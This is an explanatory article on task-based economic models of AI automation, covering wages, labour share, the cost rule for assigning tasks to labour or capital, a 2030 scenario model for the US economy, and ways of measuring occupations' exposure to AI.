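# Task-based economic models of AI automation: labour, capital and the two-group split of occupations

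## What a task-based model is and what it is used to predict

A task-based model is an economic model in which output comes from many tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Economists use such models to predict how national output, wages, employment and the division of income change when a new technology takes over some of the tasks. Economists developed the approach from the 1990s onward to study computers and industrial robots, and it is now a standard way to project the economic effects of artificial intelligence.

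A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, a 2026 web guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a nurse who draws blood, sorts incoming patients by urgency, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI may chart the vital signs and order the supplies itself, which is automation. It may also help her draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation because she still does the task, but faster. It cannot bathe a patient. It may also create new tasks for her, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed. The modeller therefore asks which of a nurse's tasks AI will take over and how that will affect demand for the rest, rather than whether AI will replace nurses.

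### Production, factors and pay

A small bakery illustrates the terms these models borrow from standard economics. Its production function gives the number of loaves it can bake with any combination of labour and capital. Labour is the bakers' working time, and capital is the oven, the mixers, the shop and the till software. AI also counts as capital, because its owners rent out its services much as they would rent out a machine.

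The marginal product of labour is the output that one more worker adds. Suppose three bakers make 204 loaves a day and a fourth brings the total to 240. The fourth baker's marginal product is 36 loaves. If each loaf brings in $4 after the cost of flour, that baker adds $144 a day, so the owner gains by hiring them only if the wage is below $144. When many bakeries compete for the same bakers, the wage settles at $144 for all four. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, likewise assume that labour markets across a whole economy are competitive and that the wage equals labour's marginal product.

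The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. The bakery takes in $960 a day, pays $576 to its four bakers and leaves $384 for whoever owns the oven and the shop, so its labour share is 60 percent. Anthropic gives the same round figure for the United States today. Measured values depend on which sectors and whose earnings statisticians count, and some are lower. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, the American share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

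Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP growth is output growth minus the contribution of extra inputs, with each input weighted by its share of income. If the bakery adds 10 percent more working hours, keeps the same equipment and bakes 8 percent more bread, the extra hours account for 6 percent (labour's 0.6 share of income × 10) and TFP has risen by the other 2 percent, perhaps because of a better baking schedule.

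### Why better machines could not lower wages

Before tasks, economists mostly let technology enter as a multiplier on one of the inputs:

$$Y = F(A_K K,\; A_L L)$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, and $A_K$ and $A_L$ are the productivity of capital and labour. In a bakery whose capital is its ovens, doubling $A_K$ has the same effect as doubling the number of ovens. The equation cannot represent an oven taking over a baker's job.

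That omission limits what the equation can predict about pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo work out both cases with the amounts of capital and labour held fixed. Write $s_K$ for capital's share of income and $\sigma_{KL}$ for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative price changes. A 1 percent improvement in capital raises the wage by $s_K/\sigma_{KL}$ percent, which is never negative. A 1 percent improvement in labour changes the wage by $1 - s_K/\sigma_{KL}$ percent, which is negative only if the elasticity is smaller than capital's share. Capital's share is about 0.3 to 0.4 and most estimates of the elasticity lie between 0.5 and 1, so the wage rises in this case too. With a capital share of 0.4 and an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, a 1 percent improvement in capital raises the wage by 0.8 percent and a 1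 percent improvement in labour raises it by 0.2 percent.

This approach also has trouble explaining why the labour share has declined across advanced economies since the 1980s. With an elasticity below 1, better machines *increase* the workers' share of income. In the simplest version, the Cobb–Douglas function that Robert Solow used in his growth theory of the 1950s, the share is fixed because, as *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains, the function's exponents are the income shares.

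The same problem arose in studies of inequality. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, examined what they call the canonical model, in which high-skill and low-skill workers do different kinds of work and technology makes one group or the other more productive. In that model, technological progress always raises everyone's wages, but the real earnings of low-skill American workers, especially men, had fallen significantly over four decades.

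A task-based model can produce that fall because a machine can take a task away from a worker. This affects the wage in two ways. The machine does the task more cheaply, so output grows and raises demand for the work that people still do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. The displacement effect pushes the wage down, because the same number of workers now share fewer tasks and an additional worker adds less value. The wage can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, but the labour share always falls.

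Suppose the bakery is a whole economy whose four bakers have nowhere else to work, and a machine takes over the shaping of loaves. If output rises by 3 percent, to $988.80, while the labour share drops from 60 to 57 percent, the bakers divide $563.60, or about $141 each instead of $144. If output rises by 10 percent instead, with the same drop in the labour share, each baker earns about $150.

The machines most likely to lower wages are mediocre ones, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies. They are cheap enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to add much output. In one numerical example, automation lowers the wage whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, and the American capital stock is worth about 3 years. The example is an illustration, far from an estimate, because it assumes that machines and people are equally productive at every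 task. It also holds the capital stock fixed, and the pressure on wages eases as owners build more machines.

### Where the approach comes from

The idea of machines that replace workers job by job goes back to Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which models innovations that need less labour but more capital. In the model, only countries with high productivity adopt these innovations, because only their wages are high enough to justify the machines. Adoption then widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

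Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, made tasks measurable. They separated routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that can be programmed, from nonroutine ones, and combined official job descriptions with employment data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work shrank most in the industries that computerised fastest. Shifts in tasks explain 60 percent of the estimated rise in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998, and almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. Their examples of nonroutine work included driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Machines now do both, so a modeller has to treat the set of tasks machines can do as an input that changes over time.

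In their 2011 handbook chapter, Acemoglu and Autor let firms assign each task to workers of three skill levels, machines or foreign suppliers, with the canonical model as a special case. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, added the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. These new tasks counter automation's downward pressure on wages and the labour share, so the labour share can hold steady as long as the two keep pace.

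The framework fits past data on relative wages well. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) divides American workers into 500 groups by age, gender, race and whether they were born in the country, and follows them from 1980 to 2016. A group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation saw its wage fall by 12 percent relative to other groups. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 percent of the change in wages between groups. But comparing groups cannot show whether automation raised or lowered everyone's pay, which requires a model of the whole economy.

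### A worked example for AI

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, builds such a model for the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, though the paper presents its views as the authors' own. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, commented on a draft without endorsing the conclusions. Korinek and his co-authors responded by letting AI raise the return on capital and letting wages diverge between occupations. Other objections remain open, and some reviewers doubt that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

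Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and rest on different frameworks, so it is hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree about AI or about economics. Korinek and colleagues therefore express these differences in one set of equations with a few adjustable numbers, and define a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the substantial one, which supplies most of the numbers below, is not a central forecast, although it resembles those that banks and consultancies published in 2023. The model also gives nearly the same GDP as in the substantial scenario when it uses the answers of a typical respondent in their survey of 10,980 US adults.

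Labour or capital performs each task in the model, whichever is cheaper. The market for finished goods is perfectly competitive, so no firm can influence prices, goods sell at cost, and savings from AI go to buyers as lower prices rather than to firms as profit. The number of people who want to work does not depend on wages, but owners supply 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent rise in the rent it earns. Workers belong either to a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office occupations), which AI affects directly, or to an all-other group, which it does not. Moving between the groups takes time, and some of those who have to move are unemployed in the meantime.

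Five quantities describe AI itself. Korinek and colleagues start the first three at rough estimates for mid-2026 and let them rise over time, and they hold the other two constant.

| Quantity | Meaning | Mid-2026 | Substantial scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach ($m$) | share of all labour tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect | 14% | 30% |
| Adoption ($d$) | share of the performances of those tasks in which workers or firms actually use AI | 10% | 40% |
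| Gain per task ($a$) | fall in the cost of a task when AI is used, in logarithms | 0.35 | 0.45, or about 57% more output per unit of cost |
| Automation share ($\psi$) | fraction of AI use in which AI does the task itself | 75% | 75% |
| Reinstatement ratio ($\rho$) | new tasks for workers per task automated | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two further parameters set how hard it is for a displaced worker to find a job in the other group and how fast employers there advertise openings. The model leaves out recessions, financial turmoil, catastrophic risks and robots that could do physical work. Its projections stop at 2030 largely because it omits such robots.

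### Reading "percent above the no-AI path"

Most of the model's results are comparisons with how the US economy would have developed without AI. On this path, the labour force grows by 0.33 percent a year and output per worker by 1.67 percent, so GDP grows by 2 percent. Workers receive 60 percent of income throughout.

If GDP in 2024 is set at 100, it reaches 112.7 at the start of 2030 without AI and 122.1 in the substantial scenario, which is 8.3 percent higher (122.1 / 112.7 = 1.083). In 2025 prices, that is $36.3 trillion instead of about $33.5 trillion. The 8.3 percent is the total gap between the two paths at the start of 2030, not a yearly growth rate or the growth since 2024, which is 22.1 percent in that scenario. Korinek and colleagues often write such gaps as logarithms, here 0.080, because logarithms can be added, while percentage changes have to be multiplied together. For small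 gaps, the two measures are nearly equal.

A negative gap can be mistaken for a fall in wages. Cognitive wages in the substantial scenario are 0.3 percent below the no-AI path in 2030, but that path rises by 1.67 percent a year, so those wages are still about 10 percent higher than in 2024 after inflation. Anthropic's web guide describes them as "essentially flat", which is true only relative to the no-AI path. The employment figures instead give the change since mid-2026 in a group's share of the labour force.

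The assumed 2 percent growth rate without AI has little effect on the gap between the two lines. If the economy without AI would have grown by 1.5 percent a year, both lines shift down and the distance between them hardly changes, because it depends almost entirely on the AI quantities in the table. The assumption matters a great deal, however, for testing a scenario against real GDP figures. National accounts record only actual GDP, not what it would have been without AI, and an error of half a point a year in the no-AI path adds up to 3 percent by 2030, nearly twice the effect of AI in the modest scenario.

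### The order of the steps

A modeller builds a task-based projection in steps, each using the result of the one before. The first step is a rule that assigns each task to labour or capital. The modeller then uses measures of exposure to identify which tasks AI can affect, and sorts occupations into two groups by their exposure. The rise in overall productivity depends on how many tasks AI can affect, how widely it is adopted and how much it raises productivity in each task, and the supply of capital determines how much of that rise goes to wages. The tasks that the exposed group loses determine how many of its workers must move to other occupations, and frictions in job search determine how long they go without work. Finally, the modeller tests the assumptions by using finer groups, dropping perfect competition and the fixed supply of labour, and comparing the predictions with what has happened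 to jobs and pay since AI tools came into use.

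## Assigning each task to labour or capital

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the rule that gives each task to the cheaper of labour and capital follows from two equations. The first combines the tasks into output:

$$Y=\left(\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\, y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that firms carry out, $\omega_i$ is the task's share of spending in a base year, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity across tasks. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because $\sigma$ stays the same at all prices. The second equation gives the ways to produce each task:

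$$y_i=\alpha_{L,i}\,\ell_i+\alpha_{K,i}\,k_i$$

Firms put $\ell_i$ hours of labour and $k_i$ hours of capital into the task. An hour of labour produces $\alpha_{L,i}$ units of the task, and an hour of capital produces $\alpha_{K,i}$. The equation adds the two terms, so a unit produced by a machine counts the same as a unit produced by a worker. Labour and capital are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, even if one task is a poor substitute for another.

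If the wage is $w$ an hour and capital rents for $r$ an hour, a unit of the task costs $w/\alpha_{L,i}$ from a worker and $r/\alpha_{K,i}$ from a machine. Competition pushes firms to the cheaper one, so capital does the task if

$$\frac{\alpha_{K,i}}{\alpha_{L,i}}>\frac{r}{w}$$

Capital does a task when the machine's output relative to the worker's exceeds its rental price relative to the wage. Ranking all tasks by relative output gives the cut-off above which capital does them. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this rule to the American economy since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

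### A five-task example

Suppose an insurer needs five tasks to settle a claim. A worker earns $20 an hour and completes one unit of any task per hour. A machine, such as a computer running AI software, rents for $10 an hour. The cut-off is 10/20 = 0.5, so the machine does every task at which it completes more than half a unit per hour.

| Task | Machine's output per hour | Unit cost, machine | Unit cost, worker | Who does it |
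|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting post | 0.9 | $11.11 | $20 | Machine |
| Entering data | 0.6 | $16.67 | $20 | Machine |
| Drafting letters | 0.45 | $22.22 | $20 | Worker |
| Assessing damage | 0.3 | $33.33 | $20 | Worker |
| Visiting claimants | 0.1 | $100 | $20 | Worker |

The machine is slower than the worker at all five tasks, but it does two of them because an hour of machine time costs half as much as an hour of labour.

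If the drafting software improves to 0.9 letters an hour, a letter costs $11.11 and the insurer saves 44 percent by switching. If it improves to only 0.52, a letter costs $19.23 and the insurer saves 4 percent, or 77 cents. The insurer switches all the drafting in both cases, because the rule depends only on which cost is lower, and workers lose $20 of pay on every letter.

A task can also return from capital to labour. If the rental price rises to $11, the cut-off rises to 0.55, a letter from the slower software costs $21.15, and drafting returns to the workers. The faster software would keep the task until the rental price passed $18. Korinek and colleagues show that, in general, a task stays with capital unless the rental price rises, relative to the wage, by more than the gain from using AI. In their substantial scenario, the rental price in 2030 is 4.6 percent above the no-AI path and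 the average wage is 1.9 percent above it. That is a relative rise of less than 3 percent against a gain of 57 percent, so no task goes back. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks do not go back, which they find plausible because their data cover periods of a decade or more.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

To see what the switch does to pay, suppose that customers spend $1,000 on settled claims both before and after it. Give the five tasks equal weight, set $\sigma$ to 0.5 as in the running example, and hold the wage and the rental price fixed. If $c_i$ is the unit cost of task $i$, the first equation implies that a settled claim costs

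$$P=\left(\sum_i \omega_i\, c_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Drafting software | Cost of a letter | Cost of a settled claim | Workers' pay out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 an hour (workers draft) | $20.00 | $17.36 | $644 |
| 0.52 an hour | $19.23 | $17.21 | $431 |
| 0.9 an hour | $11.11 | $15.51 | $454 |

Displacement costs workers the $215 they earned by drafting letters, and the productivity effect offsets part of this loss. With the faster software, $1,000 settles 12 percent more claims. Each claim still needs someone to assess the damage and visit the claimant, so the people who do that work earn about $25 more. With the slower software, they earn about $2 more.

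The slower software is an example of "so-so" automation, which Acemoglu and colleagues explain with the second equation. Because labour and capital substitute so easily within a task, a small cost advantage can shift a lot of work from labour to capital while adding little output. In a whole economy, the wage and the rental price of capital would also change.

Reinstatement is the offsetting effect of new tasks for people, such as checking the letters the software drafts. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) break down industry data and attribute the slow growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

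The substantial scenario includes both displacement and reinstatement. With a reach of 30 percent and adoption of 40 percent, firms use AI in 12 percent of all performances of labour's tasks. AI displaces labour in three quarters of these, or 9 percent of the total. New tasks offset a quarter of that loss, leaving labour with 6.75 percent fewer tasks. Korinek and colleagues place the new tasks in the same cognitive occupations that lost the old ones and assume they add nothing to output.

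Other models treat new tasks differently, so a modeller who borrows a number from one should check its convention. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) has no separate term for new tasks and treats every shift in its cut-off as net of them, so adding a reinstatement ratio to its figures would count the new tasks twice. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, pointing out that if every task is essential, adding one could easily lower output. They instead model inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

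### Automation and augmentation

AI raises $\alpha_L$ when it helps a worker and $\alpha_K$ when it does the task itself. If a damage assessor with an AI assistant completes 1.25 assessments an hour, the cost of an assessment falls from $20 to $16 and the task stays with labour. Korinek and colleagues assume that both uses lower a task's cost by the same proportion, so the split between them has almost no effect on total productivity. It has a large effect on who earns the income, because only automation moves the task's wage bill to capital.

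Acemoglu and colleagues object to calling every technology that helps workers "augmenting". A better drill makes a worker more productive only at drilling, and they find that such improvements tend to have small effects on wages. New tasks raise wages far more. In their American data, when new tasks expanded a group of workers' tasks by 10 percent, the group's relative wage rose by 8.5 percent and its hours by 26 percent.

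They also separate automation from improvements to machines that already do a task, such as a faster post-sorting machine. These improvements always raise wages, as better capital did in the older models. The running example leaves them out. Korinek and colleagues do not model productivity growth in tasks that capital performed before 2024, and they acknowledge that this omits a source of growth and of support for the labour share.

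### What the elasticity across tasks does

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. In a task-based model, different equations describe these two cases. The self-checkout machine and the cashier do the same task, so the second equation assigns it to whichever is cheaper. The autopilot and the pilot do different tasks on the same flight, so the first equation determines, through $\sigma$, how a cheaper autopilot affects the pilot.

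Take the 44 percent fall in the cost of drafting letters. The table compares drafting with a task whose cost has not changed.

| $\sigma$ | Change in the amount of drafting | Change in spending on drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +19% | −34% |
| 0.5 | +34% | −25% |
| 1 | +80% | 0 |
| 2 | +224% | +80% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, tasks are complements. If automation makes a task cheaper, firms buy more of it but spend less on it in total, so a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that people still do. This partly protects the labour share. When the elasticity is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and spending shifts towards the automated tasks. When it is exactly 1, each task's share of spending stays fixed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* uses this convenient case before generalising the function in an appendix.

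The elasticity also determines how many workers an assisted task needs. In the substantial scenario, a worker with AI needs 36 percent less time per unit by 2030. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, buyers want about 25 percent more units, so total work time falls by only about 20 percent. With $\sigma$ at 1 it would not fall, and with $\sigma$ above 1 the task would need more workers.

Over longer periods, $\sigma$ can affect which tasks machines learn to do. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks are complements, capital flows to the tasks with the least data, and automation spreads steadily to every task. When tasks are substitutes, capital instead flows to the tasks that machines already do well, which could in principle confine automation to a few tasks. The model still leads to full automation unless $\sigma$ exceeds a limit that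 depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish.

### How good is the evidence that tasks are complements?

The evidence for the value of 0.5 is indirect. Korinek and colleagues take it from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, and it originally comes from Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. An occupation is a much larger unit than a task, and another study of occupations, by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, gives a value above 1.

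Jones and Tonetti choose $\sigma$ using the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. When machines get cheaper, firms use them more in the tasks machines already do and also give them additional tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, while $\sigma$ reflects only the first, so that elasticity should be an upper limit for $\sigma$. They cite a mean estimate of 0.3 from a survey of the literature, 0.5 to 0.7 from one recent paper and 0.4 to 0.5 from another, and they set $\sigma$ to 0.3. If the survey's mean is right, the 0.5 in the running example is too high.

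They also note that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If tasks were substitutes, falling computer prices should have raised that share, especially as computers were taking on more tasks at the time. This supports an elasticity of substitution below 1 but does not establish its exact value. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the running example, so the two are not independent evidence.

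None of this evidence covers one use of $\sigma$ in the running example. Korinek and colleagues count each performance of a task separately, so that AI can review some contracts while lawyers review others, and they apply the same $\sigma$ of 0.5 between the two. That is reasonable if each client needs their own contract reviewed, but much less so if clients can choose between a cheap AI review and an expensive human one, because many would then take the cheap one. The assumed adoption path has to account for that switching.

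### Weak links

With $\sigma$ below 1, the tasks that stay hard to automate keep total output finite, even with an infinite amount of every other task. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links. Suppose that sorting post, entering data and drafting letters all became free at the insurer. At an unchanged wage, a settled claim would still cost $3.20 with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and $5.40 with $\sigma$ at 0.3, because people would still have to assess the damage and visit the claimant. With $\sigma$ at 1, the cost would drop to zero. The gains can still be large when $\sigma$ is below 1, since at $3.20 the same money settles more than five times as many claims as before.

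Jones and Tonetti reconstruct a history in which machines gradually take over tasks. If drafting software improves slowly, the insurer switches when it reaches 0.5 letters an hour, but saves money only later, as the software continues to improve faster than people do. Since 1950, they estimate, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Had the set of automated tasks stayed as it was in 1950, American TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. These figures are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

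AI may depart from this pattern because one release can take it from useless to good at a task, so the first switch already saves a lot. Korinek and colleagues in effect assume such jumps, since each use of AI in the substantial scenario lowers log costs by at least 0.35.

Economists and AI researchers disagree sharply about how long the remaining weak links, the tasks not yet automated, will limit growth. Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model would become infinite around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to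 this idea.

The argument does not show which tasks will remain with people, so a sceptic can accept a low $\sigma$ and still expect rapid growth if they think AI and robots will soon take over nearly all tasks.

### Where the assignment goes wrong

The cost rule assigns the whole of a task to either labour or capital. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) derives the same result inside a single firm, where the cheapest option gets the whole task unless two options tie or some constraint applies, such as a required minimum of human work. Besides the price of the software, the paper counts the software's development cost, spread over the number of uses, and the risk of errors, legal breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. These additions matter most when the software is so-so. An expected error cost of $1 a letter would exceed the 77-cent saving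 from the slower drafting software, while the faster software would still save money at any error cost below $8.89 a letter.

In practice, many tasks are split between labour and capital. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) explain why a firm may prefer this. Making an AI system fairly accurate is often cheap, but the last few points of accuracy can cost far more than all the earlier gains, so it is often cheapest to automate only part of a task and leave the rest to people. They applied this to 420 computer vision tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find how accurate each task has to be. For a firm that builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for about 11 percent of the wages spent on these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

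Their result depends on who pays for the accuracy. When many firms share one AI service, the development cost per firm falls, and the firms that adopt it typically automate most of the task. General-purpose models that are already accurate enough would have a similar effect. A modeller can often make the cost rule work by dividing a task into smaller ones, so that drafting a letter and checking it count as separate tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues, for example, treat the programming and maintenance of a robot as separate tasks. They concede that workers also use tools such as hammers, but argue that this changes little as long as the tools' share of the cost is small.

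Dividing tasks more finely does not help when the quality of one affects the value of another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker has eight hours to assess a claim and write the report. The quality of each task equals the fraction of the day spent on it, and the value of the job is the product of the two qualities. Four hours on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software writes the report with a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend all eight hours on the assessment, and the job is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The firm gains by using the software even though it is worse than the worker at writing reports.

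A firm that compared costs task by task would miss this gain. Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automating any of them to be profitable, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable.

The order of tasks can also affect which ones go to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain. A firm may then give AI a step that a person would do better, because AI already runs the steps on either side and handing the work back and forth is costly. In the paper's data, the steps AI carries out cluster together, and a step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbour already has. Finer models also address how tasks combine into jobs.

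The last weakness is that the automation share should, by the logic of the cost rule, be a result of the model. Suppose the insurer can either use AI software that drafts 0.52 letters an hour, at $19.23 a letter, or give a worker an AI assistant and have them draft 1.25 letters an hour, at $16 a letter. The insurer chooses the assistant. If the rental price of the software fell to $8 an hour, a letter would cost $15.38 and the insurer would automate. The split between automation and augmentation therefore depends on wages, rental prices and how good each kind of AI is.

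Korinek and colleagues instead fix the share at 50, 75 or 90 percent, depending on the scenario. They assume that the technology determines it, so a firm never has both options for the same task. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* also takes its cut-off from outside the model. The 50 percent share is close to the proportion of current AI use that resembles automation, and the other two are assumptions about how that proportion will change. The choice of share has almost no effect on productivity, but the substantial scenario would take 4.5 percent of labour's tasks with a share of 50 percent and 8.1 percent with a share of 90 percent.

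## Measuring how exposed each occupation is to AI

To apply the cost rule, a modeller must know how well AI does each task. Nobody has measured this for the thousands of tasks in an economy, so economists use exposure scores instead. Depending on the measure, a score gives the share of an occupation's work that AI could speed up or the share for which people already use AI. In the running example, one of these scores provides the reach, which is the share of all labour tasks that AI can affect.

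### From a task list to one number

Most scores start from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The version behind *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. A researcher gives each task $t$ a score $e_t$ between 0 and 1 and averages the scores over the tasks in occupation $o$:

$$E_o=\sum_t w_{o,t}\,e_t$$

The weights $w_{o,t}$ add up to 1 within each occupation. A second average, with each occupation weighted by its share of employment or total pay, gives one figure for a group of occupations or the whole economy.

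The choice of weights can change the result a lot. Suppose AI can draft letters but cannot do any of an insurance clerk's other three tasks. With equal weights, the clerk's exposure is 25 percent. If the weights are shares of working time and the clerk spends 60 percent of the day drafting, exposure is 60 percent. Eloundou and colleagues count the tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice as much as those it labels "supplemental". They admit that ignoring how much each task matters to the job gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

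Time is the better weight for a task-based model, because a task's share of the wage bill is proportional to the time workers spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay. O\*NET does not record the hours spent on each task, so researchers have to estimate them, for example from how often workers do the task.

### Ratings of what AI could do

Eloundou and her co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. They call a task directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this. A second group of tasks is exposed only if someone builds additional software on top of the model. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks, and the three resulting measures differ only in how much weight they give the second group.

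| Score | Weight on tasks that need extra software | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| ζ | 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The most quoted result, which uses β, is that about 80 percent of American workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. Much of this exposure depends on the extra software. In the version that *Science* published in 2024, a simple chatbot could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8 percent of jobs. Adding existing and likely future software raises that share to 46 percent. A high β or ζ was therefore largely a forecast about products not yet built.

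The ratings are also subjective. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 66 percent of tasks when choosing among all three categories, and on 82 percent when judging only whether a task was exposed at all. The human raters knew language models well but came from few occupations, and they often scored a general activity without knowing who did it. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant emailing confirmations.

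Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) rated abilities instead of individual tasks, using O\*NET's descriptions of the abilities each occupation requires, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. They estimated how far AI had advanced in each ability and gave high scores to occupations that depend on the abilities where it had advanced most. The scores range from roughly −2 to 2. A modeller can use them to rank occupations, but they are not shares of tasks, so they can't be used as the reach.

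### Records of what people use AI for

Peter McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff added data on actual use in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They start from the O\*NET task lists and the β ratings, and check which tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A task counts as covered if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and its work-related use on Claude passes a minimum level. Automated use gets full weight and assistive use gets half. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time.

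This example returns to the insurance clerk, using invented time shares and scores. Suppose many firms have Claude enter data unaided, people use it to help draft letters, and hardly anyone uses it to assess damage.

| Task | Share of time | Rated feasibility (β) | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 30% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drafting letters | 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Assessing damage | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
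| Visiting claimants | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| **Clerk's exposure** | | **58%** | **45%** |

In practice, the gap between feasible and observed use is often much wider. In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic reports a β of 94 percent and observed exposure of 33 percent. A language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but the Claude data show no sign of this use. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can keep use below what is feasible. The ratings do work well as an outer boundary, since 97 percent of Claude use falls on tasks rated feasible.

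A task counts as covered once it passes the minimum, even if people still usually do it without AI. Observed exposure therefore measures which tasks people use AI for. A modeller still needs a separate figure for adoption, the share of times a task is done with AI.

Records from a single assistant also depend on who its customers are. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American employment but produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment and produce 0.7 percent of conversations. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the exposure score from different sources of conversations and estimated its link to employment each time. Switching from consumer to business conversations with Claude reversed the sign of the estimate. Their score weights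 occupations by their share of conversations, so it is more sensitive to the mix of customers than a measure that only requires a minimum level of use. But occupations whose members rarely use Claude also have more difficulty reaching that minimum.

A conversation also does not identify the user's occupation, so a classifier has to guess which task it belongs to. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) show in *Working with AI* that even the activity can be ambiguous. If someone asks Microsoft's Copilot how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it. They score the two activities separately, which helps distinguish work that AI assists from work that it performs.

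### Asking workers

Surveys avoid both problems because they sample workers, including those who do not use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they regularly did with generative AI. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. This is probably a lower limit, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

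The survey and the Claude data can differ widely for the same occupation. Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67 percent, the third highest on Anthropic's list, but only 27 percent of them use generative AI at work. Both figures can be right, because a company can send its documents to Claude automatically and have AI enter the data without a keyer. The survey would miss this use, although it is the most likely to replace keyers. For computer programmers, who mostly use AI themselves, the figures are close, at 75 percent for observed exposure and 81 percent for AI use in the survey.

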